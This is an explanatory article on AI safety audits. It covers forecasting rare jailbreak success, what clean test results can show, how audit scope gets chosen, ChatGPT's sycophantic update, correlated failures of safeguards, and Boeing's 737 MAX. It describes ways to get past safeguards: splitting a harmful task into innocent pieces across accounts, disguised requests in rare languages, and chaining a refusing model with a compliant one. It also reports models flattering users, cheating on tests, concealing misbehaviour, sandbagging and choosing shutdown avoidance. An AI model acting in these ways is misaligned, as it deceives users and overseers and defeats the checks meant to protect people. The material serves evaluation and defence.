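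Most of the risk usually comes from a few requests with high probabilities, so the method uses only the highest ones. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many kinds of data these points will fall roughly on a straight line. The researchers extend the line to forecast how high the worst request would score in a much larger sample.

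For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. Auditors could therefore predict a usable attack from a test that recorded no failures.

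To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 requests for information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across these settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

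Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific reply, such as a sentence naming the ingredients of chlorine gas. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each request and looked for a telltale keyword. They forecast when the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were right. They also tested whether 100,000 sets of standing instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of how many sets would do this were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 12,000.

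This only partly answers the older literature, because the forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. The experiments did not include attackers who learn from each refusal or users who change over time. They also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold beyond the range they tested, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of requests. The method is also hard to use on agents. Running each of 1,000 day-long tasks 100 times would take 100,000 days of computing.

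### Cannot, will not, or is prevented

A developer might use a clean result to claim that a model cannot do something, that it will not do it, or that safeguards stop it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 show how easily a reader could confuse these claims. OpenAI asked the model detailed questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. Before OpenAI added safety measures, GPT-4.5 scored 25% on ideation, 28% on acquisition, 59% on magnification, 0% on formulation and 19% on release. Afterwards, it scored 0% on all five because it refused to answer. A tester with only the later version would have seen five zeros, of which only the one for formulation reflected what the model knew, and even there OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on ability.

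A clean result best supports the claim that a model cannot do something, provided the model falls well short of the danger threshold. If it fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, even with the testers' help, a modest error in the test won't change the conclusion. For example, if METR's estimate of the length of tasks GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete had been seven times too low, the true figure would still have been under the 20 hours that METR considered too short for a catastrophe.

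A wide margin is informative only if the test could have measured a higher score. METR checked this by constructing an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, so the suite could have measured a longer time horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The composite's figure is inflated, as METR acknowledged, because the method picks the luckiest result on each task after the fact.

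Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind any conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers must have thought of all the relevant routes to harm. Any model that can do the dangerous thing must also be able to do the test tasks, since otherwise it could fail the test and still find another way. And the testers must have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart say that unless a developer can justify these assumptions, nobody should infer anything about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

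Weak elicitation can make a margin look wider than it is. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex harness, its estimated time horizon was under an hour, about a third of what it was in METR's own harness. A tester who used only the Codex harness would have made the model look much safer. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a revised set of tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Errors of this size would not erase a sevenfold margin, but they might erase a 1.5-fold one.

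If the worry is human misuse, testers can give themselves advantages that attackers won't have, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to retrain it. Barnett and Thiergart think this might justify assuming that the tests drew out enough of the model's abilities. For harm that a model might cause by itself, testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and the model could deliberately hold back. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption in this case.

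The claim that a model **will not** do something is harder to support, because the model has the ability and the claim depends on how often it uses it. The rule of three applies in full, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A very clean result could therefore be a bad sign. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some reassurance from how openly the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer of these faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks pre-release testing can't distinguish better behaviour from better concealment, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

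The failure rate on ordinary requests hardly matters when judging whether safeguards will stop an attacker, because the attacker chooses the requests. A clean red-teaming exercise therefore shows only that these testers didn't get through with the time and methods they had. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that nobody could have predicted from the average failure rate on ordinary requests.

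### What METR's conclusions rested on

METR's test of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 shows how modest a conclusion can be when an evaluator has little time. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint and ran quick experiments with a harness tuned for a different model, OpenAI's o1. It measured a time horizon of around 30 minutes. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results and helped METR interpret them. Both sets of results placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, which made each more believable. But the harness may have lowered the model's performance, and METR concluded that testing a model after training lets outsiders give only "limited safety assurances". It suggested that stronger assurances might require testing during training, testing for sandbagging and allowing for known gaps in elicitation.

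That November, METR reached a more ambitious conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It added that, if trends held, OpenAI's further development over the next six months would also pose little risk of automating AI research or of models surviving independently of humans. Much of the evidence came from outside the two-week test.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from the new model | Other evidence |
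|---|---|---|
| The model is an ordinary step beyond GPT-5 | Time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and failures on two long projects | GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and OpenAI's benchmark scores |
| The tests did not badly understate its abilities | 81 transcripts, and trials of other harnesses | OpenAI's assurances about training and elicitation, and experience with earlier models |
| Models over the next six months will stay below 20 hours | The starting point for the projection | Several years of growth in OpenAI's models |
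| A model below 20 hours is unlikely to cause these catastrophes | None | How earlier agents performed outside tests |

To make the projection, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It moved the starting point 60 days earlier in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before release. It then took a value near the top of the range, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR used 20 hours as its upper bound, partly because of confidential information from OpenAI.

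The last step of METR's argument relied on the observation that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than in tests. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems yet make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. If a later model did as well in practice as in tests, this step would weaken, however carefully METR had measured the model's time horizon.

METR gave its reliance on earlier models as a reason to worry less about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have spoiled its own test results that way, but it couldn't have changed the record of the models before it. Relying on that record also makes the conclusion depend on progress continuing at something like its old pace, and METR said it couldn't rule out a sharp break.

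Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is above the projection of 13 hours 25 minutes but doesn't refute it, because the projection was for OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks. It does show that the projection was not a limit for the whole industry. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. If a similar acceleration had begun at OpenAI, a projection from years of slower growth would have been too low, and two weeks of tests on a single model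 could not have revealed it.

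## Who decides what an audit looks at, and what gets left out?

METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the risks of automated AI research and of models surviving independently of people. They did not cover whether the model would reinforce a user's paranoia or rate job applicants lower for having foreign names. Every audit leaves out some risks, and most of the choosing happens before testing begins.

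### How priorities are set

An audit usually starts from the developer's own safety policy. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to track cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion, but it dropped persuasion in April 2025. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a preprint its author rewrote from an Anthropic model's draft, links this to OpenAI's new criterion for severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, but it published no thresholds for these. The preprint names four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's policy: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

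Legal requirements can lead a developer to put a risk back into its framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to meet new requirements in California and the European Union, and it included persuasion again under the narrower name of "harmful manipulation". The preprint found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime. But the law can also let developers decide what to cover. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that it leaves outside assessment almost entirely to their discretion. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework works from the list of risks in that framework.

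The choice of evaluator narrows the list further. A developer will learn about biology from SecureBio and about deception from Apollo. CAISI works largely on national-security risks such as hacking, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators also choose their engagements, based partly on how risky the system seems and partly on what they expect to learn, for example whether they could try a new kind of access.

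Evaluators who have only days to work mostly run tests they already have. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found several narrow tests for the risks of general-purpose models, most of them built for research. Even a serious risk is easy to leave out of a one-week plan if nobody has built a test for it.

The developer decides what access to offer assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes developers engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the developers. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days for its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, reduced the scope, and then received only four days. Even generous access can rule out some questions. Testers who measure a model's hacking ability want a special account with no rate limits or interference, but that account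 can't show whether the company would catch a criminal. Testing that requires an ordinary account that the company monitors like any other, and legal protection for testers who break the terms of use.

### What current assessments cover and neglect

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments that used non-public information, relying on their own experience where little was published. They found that most of this work measures what a model can do and, increasingly, what it tends to do. It mainly covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, along with a model's tendency to deceive. Testers also tend to look for harm from a single use of a system rather than from use over weeks or months.

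Work on safeguards is comparatively rare. Some specialised firms test how well a system resists jailbreaks, but few outsiders test the defences of the whole service, for instance by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and sending them through several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this method, and real attackers have since used it. Outsiders have also done little work on whether safeguards are sufficient for a clearly defined threat model. Assessors can rarely see how a company makes safety decisions, and the survey identified no explicit outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

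They propose that audits cover four categories of risk, and they compared these with company policies and with the main laws and codes:

| Risk category | Examples | Policies of seven large companies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Unintended system behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
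| Information security | Theft of a model or of customer data | Fully included | Fully included | Fully included |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis, help with self-harm | Partly included | Not included | Partly included |

The table compares documents, so "fully included" doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has tested for the risk. Information security is covered best in the table, and many developers hire conventional security auditors. But according to the same survey, outsiders give much less scrutiny to security problems specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the network).

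To see whether the four categories leave much out, the authors checked them against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is decent evidence that the categories cover harms that people notice and report. The authors deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they let AI do their analysis.

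### An illustrative budget of fifteen person-days

Suppose three testers have five days each with a new chatbot, and there are four risks they could test for. For each risk, they estimate the chance that the chatbot has a serious problem, the chance that their test would find it, and how much harm the developer would avoid by fixing it, on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying these three estimates gives the harm they can expect to avoid by running the test. All the numbers here are invented.

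| Risk | Chance of a problem | Chance the test finds it | Harm avoided if found | Person-days needed | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping criminals break into networks | 30% | 50% | 100 | 7 | 15 |
| Deleting users' files | 40% | 75% | 30 | 5 | 9 |
| Encouraging users' delusions | 50% | 80% | 20 | 3 | 8 |
| Helping a novice make a pathogen | 2% | 40% | 1,000 | 10 | 8 |

The best plan is to run the first three tests, which use all fifteen person-days and avoid 32 units of expected harm. This plan leaves out the pathogen test, even though that test covers a risk whose harm is ten times greater than any other. The pathogen test takes ten days because it needs human volunteers, which leaves time for only one of the two shorter tests. Running it with the file test would avoid 17 units.

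The testers skipped the pathogen risk, so the audit does nothing to reduce it. Before the audit, the expected harm from the four risks is 30, 12, 10 and 20, with pathogens last. If the developer fixes everything the testers find, it falls to 15, 3, 2 and 20. Pathogens now account for half of the remaining expected harm, but the published report gives results only for the other three risks, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the pathogen risk is low.

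The plan also depends on the testers' guess about how likely a pathogen problem is. If they had put the chance at 6% instead of 2%, the pathogen and file tests together would avoid 33 units, and the best plan would drop the tests for hacking and delusions. Evidence available before the audit probably couldn't separate 2% from 6%. Running the pathogen test wouldn't settle the matter either. It misses 60% of problems, so a clean result would lower the chance of a problem only from 2% to about 1.2%.

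A risk may be missing from a report because the test took too long, the developer refused access, another evaluator was responsible for it, or nobody thought of it. Its absence is reassuring only if the auditors looked at evidence and judged the risk small, and in that case they should say so where they list what they left out.

### How a flattering model passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

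The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April. OpenAI had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

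Before release, the model went through OpenAI's usual sequence of checks. It generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

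OpenAI's expert testers also spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company's principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

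OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against the unease of a few experts. It released the model and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge such tests and had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a test of user satisfaction.

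The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test results looked good. It said volunteers would sometimes try models in an early "alpha" phase, and release notes would describe known limitations even for small updates.

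OpenAI ran all of these checks itself, and neither account mentions outside testers. It brought in external red-teamers for frontier models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. The usual kind of outside audit might well have missed the problem too, because testers looking for weapons knowledge or hacking ability would have had no reason to check whether the model flattered people.

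### Which harms should come first?

This episode gives some support to the view that scarce testing time should go to catastrophic risks. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within three days and had withdrawn the update by Tuesday, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen once it spreads. OpenAI itself distinguishes between frontier risks, which it tests for extensively before launch, and subtler problems that it expects to discover partly through real use. If a harm is irreversible, the days before a model's release may be the last chance to prevent it, and few people have the expertise to test for it.

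Some researchers also think catastrophe is fairly likely. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is a personal estimate that no test has confirmed. But the argument holds even if the probability is lower, because a small chance of so much harm would still outweigh most other entries in a table like the one above.

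The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". The Center, an American nonprofit that works on civil liberties, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The Center also noted that most of the industry's proposals target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's work on AI governance, told Between The Lines, in *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, that she and her colleagues had not focused on self-improving AI because they were thinking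 about people's experiences with technology "that's already in their lives".

The best argument on this side is that real use doesn't reveal every ordinary harm. The flattery was so blatant that users posted about it within days. But a job applicant rejected by a biased system can't compare that decision with thousands of others to find the pattern, and someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months may not notice anything to report. These harms could last for years before anyone traced them to the model, and withdrawing it then would not undo them. The Nation adds that fear of disobedient AI distracts from the damage done by AI that does exactly what its operators want. Testing such a system for disobedience would not reveal that damage.

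The two sides disagree less about a five-day audit than they seem to. Bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, which testers can't observe before release. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* criticises approaches that concentrate on models and technical tests as insufficient by themselves to address real-world harm. In a poll that The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* cites, 75% of people wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it doesn't discriminate. That duty would fall on the employer or the bank, and someone could audit them without using any of the five days for biology tests.

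Testers can look for sycophancy, by contrast, in the model itself before release, and fairly cheaply. Giving priority to catastrophes is a poor reason to have no test for harms like that. The priorities conflict when tests for both kinds of harm are expensive. Someone then has to decide how many people in psychological crisis count as much as a small chance of an epidemic, and expertise in biology or hacking doesn't qualify anyone to make that judgment.

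### Who should hold the choice

Developers know their systems best and can point testers to weaknesses that outsiders would take weeks to find. But they also benefit when auditors choose tests the model is likely to pass. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has chosen. This would remove the developer's most obvious advantage, but it would leave the choice to a small group of specialists who may prefer the risks they know how to test.

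AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. Insurers would have good reason to look for potential disasters they would have to pay for, but much less reason to look for harms that victims can't prove in court. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude AI-related harm from coverage altogether.

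Governments have a better claim to decide which harms matter most, provided people can see what they decided. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four American agencies because they had disclosed almost no details of how they test frontier models before release. The White House replied that parts of the process had to stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information. There is a good case for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but the case for hiding the list of risks seems weaker.

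The public could also have a say in what audits examine. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, members of the public gave their views on which risks were most important. OpenAI was a "committed audience" for those views, but the participants had no control over what anyone tested.

It is probably most sensible to divide the choice. A public body would publish a minimum list of risks, auditors would choose the tests and decide how to use any time left after covering the list, and the developer would supply information but could not remove a subject. California may move in this direction. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate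 AI audit.

### Changing the scope midway

Any list drawn up in advance will miss problems nobody expected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. If someone at OpenAI had been able to spend a day running targeted tests on what seemed "slightly off", the company might have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B results.

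The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) says that broad exploration can uncover problems nobody foresaw, while a fixed set of categories provides a baseline and helps ensure that assessors address the basics. An auditor who leaves the plan to follow a hunch loses some of that baseline, which makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. In the fifteen-day example, reserving three days for surprises would mean dropping the test for delusions, so those three days would have to prevent at least 8 units of expected harm to be worthwhile.

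Flexibility also makes it easier to mislead readers, even by accident. Testers who try enough unplanned questions will find something alarming by chance, and a developer under pressure could suggest a new line of inquiry just as the current one becomes awkward. Keeping the original plan with a dated record of each change would let readers judge whether either of these had happened.

A right to widen the scope is also of little use without access. A team that begins with a model and decides on day three to examine account monitoring needs ordinary accounts, legal permission and probably interviews with staff, which the developer can take longer than two days to arrange. Brundage and colleagues include the "authority to examine any area of concern" only in the top two of their four grades of audit, which they don't consider feasible yet.

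## Why can parts that pass separately be unsafe together?

Few testers have both the skills and the access to examine every part of an AI product, so audits tend to divide the work. In a hypothetical audit of a chatbot before its release, one team examines the model, another examines the filter and a third examines the account monitoring.

| Team | Finding | What the team took for granted |
|---|---|---|
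| Model | Without the filter, the model refuses open requests for help with hacking but answers harmless-looking programming questions | The filter will notice anyone who is assembling an attack |
| Filter | It blocks 99% of openly harmful requests | Account monitoring will catch people who hide what they are doing |
| Monitoring | It flags any account with ten suspicious requests in a day | The filter marks the suspicious requests |

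Suppose a customer splits a plan to break into a company's network into forty questions that each look like ordinary programming. The model answers them, and the filter does not block or flag any of them, so the monitoring software counts no suspicious requests. All three findings are still true, but each team had left this kind of attack to someone else, and nobody was assigned to compare the three reports.

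Parts that pass separately can be unsafe together because safety depends on how the parts affect one another and on who is using them. Some other properties do carry over from parts to a whole. For example, a chair contains no lead if none of its parts do.

### Four ways to mistake a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of what they call "abstraction error", in which someone draws a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company from a correct finding about one part.

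Portfolio blindness happens when auditors examine the most visible system and treat it as typical. A developer also has research models, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools that may have much broader permissions than the public chatbot. METR's projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max allowed for earlier use of a similar model inside OpenAI, but METR couldn't determine from this what such a model had permission to do.

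Configuration drift happens when someone changes the instructions, filters, tools or memory around a checkpoint but not the checkpoint itself. OpenAI's first fix for the flattering ChatGPT update was a small edit to the model's standing instructions. A similar edit could make a product more dangerous, and an auditor who had tested a copy with the old instructions would not know.

Brundage and colleagues call a third error "safe components, unsafe assembly". The flattering update is also an example, because OpenAI eventually blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Auditors who test only the model can also overstate the danger, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside a product with strong controls.

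The last error is a mismatch of security boundaries, where a company protects its public service well but the files behind it badly. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any filters or monitoring. An auditor testing the public chatbot would not detect the theft, because the results would be the same as before.

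To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reach conclusions about the company as a whole, which means examining its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for much of its computing power may be training or running a model that the auditors don't know about. An examination this broad would take months, and the case for it rests more on reasoning and examples than on a count of audits that went wrong.

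### Two safeguards that each miss one request in a hundred

Suppose one filter checks what users ask and another checks what the model answers, and each misses 1% of harmful requests. Together they would miss 1 harmful request in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) only if their misses were independent, meaning that a harmful request that gets past the first filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

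Correlation, r, measures how far the misses go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both filters always miss the same requests. When each filter misses with probability p, the definition of correlation gives

r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

which rearranges to

P(both miss) = p² + r p(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 11 in 10,000.

| Correlation | Harmful requests that get past both, per 10,000 | Chance that the second filter misses what the first has missed |
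|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 51 | 51% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

Most researchers would call a correlation of 0.1 weak, but here it makes joint failures about eleven times as common.

This can happen even if the filters have no connection with each other. Suppose 1 harmful request in 100 is disguised, perhaps by being written in a rare language, and each filter misses a third of these and about 0.67% of the rest. Each filter still misses 1% overall, and within each of the two groups, one filter's misses are independent of the other's. Yet about 12 harmful requests in 10,000 now get past both filters, and nearly all of them are disguised. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time and get through about once in nine attempts.

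Testing each filter separately can't reveal the problem, because even a million requests sent to one filter measure only p. A joint test takes fairly little work. The tester sends 10,000 harmful requests to the first filter, collects the hundred or so that it misses, and tries those on the second. About one should get through if the misses are independent, and about eleven if the correlation is 0.1. A developer might even get fewer shared misses than independent filters would have by building the second filter to cover the first one's gaps, but only a joint test could confirm that. The result applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

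### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that versions of the same program would fail independently if people wrote them separately. In N-version programming, these versions run side by side and the system uses the majority output.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They all worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs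 on the same million random cases and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed. Over the million cases, one program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed 936 times, including on all 323 cases that the Virginia program failed. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

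The students had made the same mistakes independently. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. The disguised requests are likewise harder for both filters, so both go wrong on them.

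Knight and Leveson's experiment used a single problem and short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines. They said the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still work but may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But even a flaw in the experiment would not have shown that separately written programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli judged the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

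The idea has come back now that AI can write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. If one model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. The same concern applies to a chatbot's safeguards when one company builds them all, particularly if it trains the filters on the same examples or adapts them from the model they guard.

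### Harm from models that each pass

People can also combine products from different companies, and an audit of one company would not cover the combination. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong commercial models that refused harmful requests with weaker open models that usually complied but often lacked the skill. An attacker who wanted a program with a deliberate security hole could ask the strong model for a secure program and then ask the weak model to add the hole.

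On 300 tasks of this kind, one pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. Giving both steps to the same model hardly helped, so the gain came from combining different models. Other pairs gained less, and two of the weak models could do about a quarter of the tasks alone. The rates are rough because one AI model generated the tasks and another judged the results, and all the models are now long out of date.

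The strong model never produced anything harmful, so an auditor who tested it alone would have reported, correctly, that it refused harmful requests. Jones and colleagues also had weak models write the innocent questions, so the attacker didn't need to know how to divide the task. They recommended that developers keep red-teaming a model for as long as it is in use, because someone else's new model can create a risk that didn't exist when the audit ended.

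Even without an attacker, a company may combine models by setting several agents to work together. There was little evidence on the risks of this in 2024. Jones and colleagues cited early signs that agents can collude, and a suggestion that different models tend to fail in the same ways, which does more damage when a company deploys them together.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed its reviews

The 737 MAX was an update of an older airliner, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the American accident investigator. In the cover letter to *Boeing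 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by JATR, an international panel of aviation authorities, the panel's chairman described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the air, but a false reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. If the pilot corrected the stabiliser and released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The American regulator, the FAA (2020), explained that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position. Several commands could therefore add up until the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

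Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it immediately. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that this rating let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments. Boeing checked the assumption with pilots in a simulator, and did so again after extending MCAS to low speeds. But the NTSB found that the simulator reproduced only the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause, and not the failed sensor. In a real aircraft, the failed sensor would also make the control column shake and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

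On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air aircraft more than twenty times in about six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few commands before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 more on 10 March 2019. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but eventually cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

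The JATR panel found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread its analyses over several documents and reused parts of them from the previous 737. Its study of how failures combine used an early version of MCAS that worked only at high speed. Boeing didn't update the study when it introduced MCAS, because the study already covered a worse case, in which one sensor failed and the other gave false readings. A false reading from just one sensor seemed milder, so Boeing never analyzed it properly.

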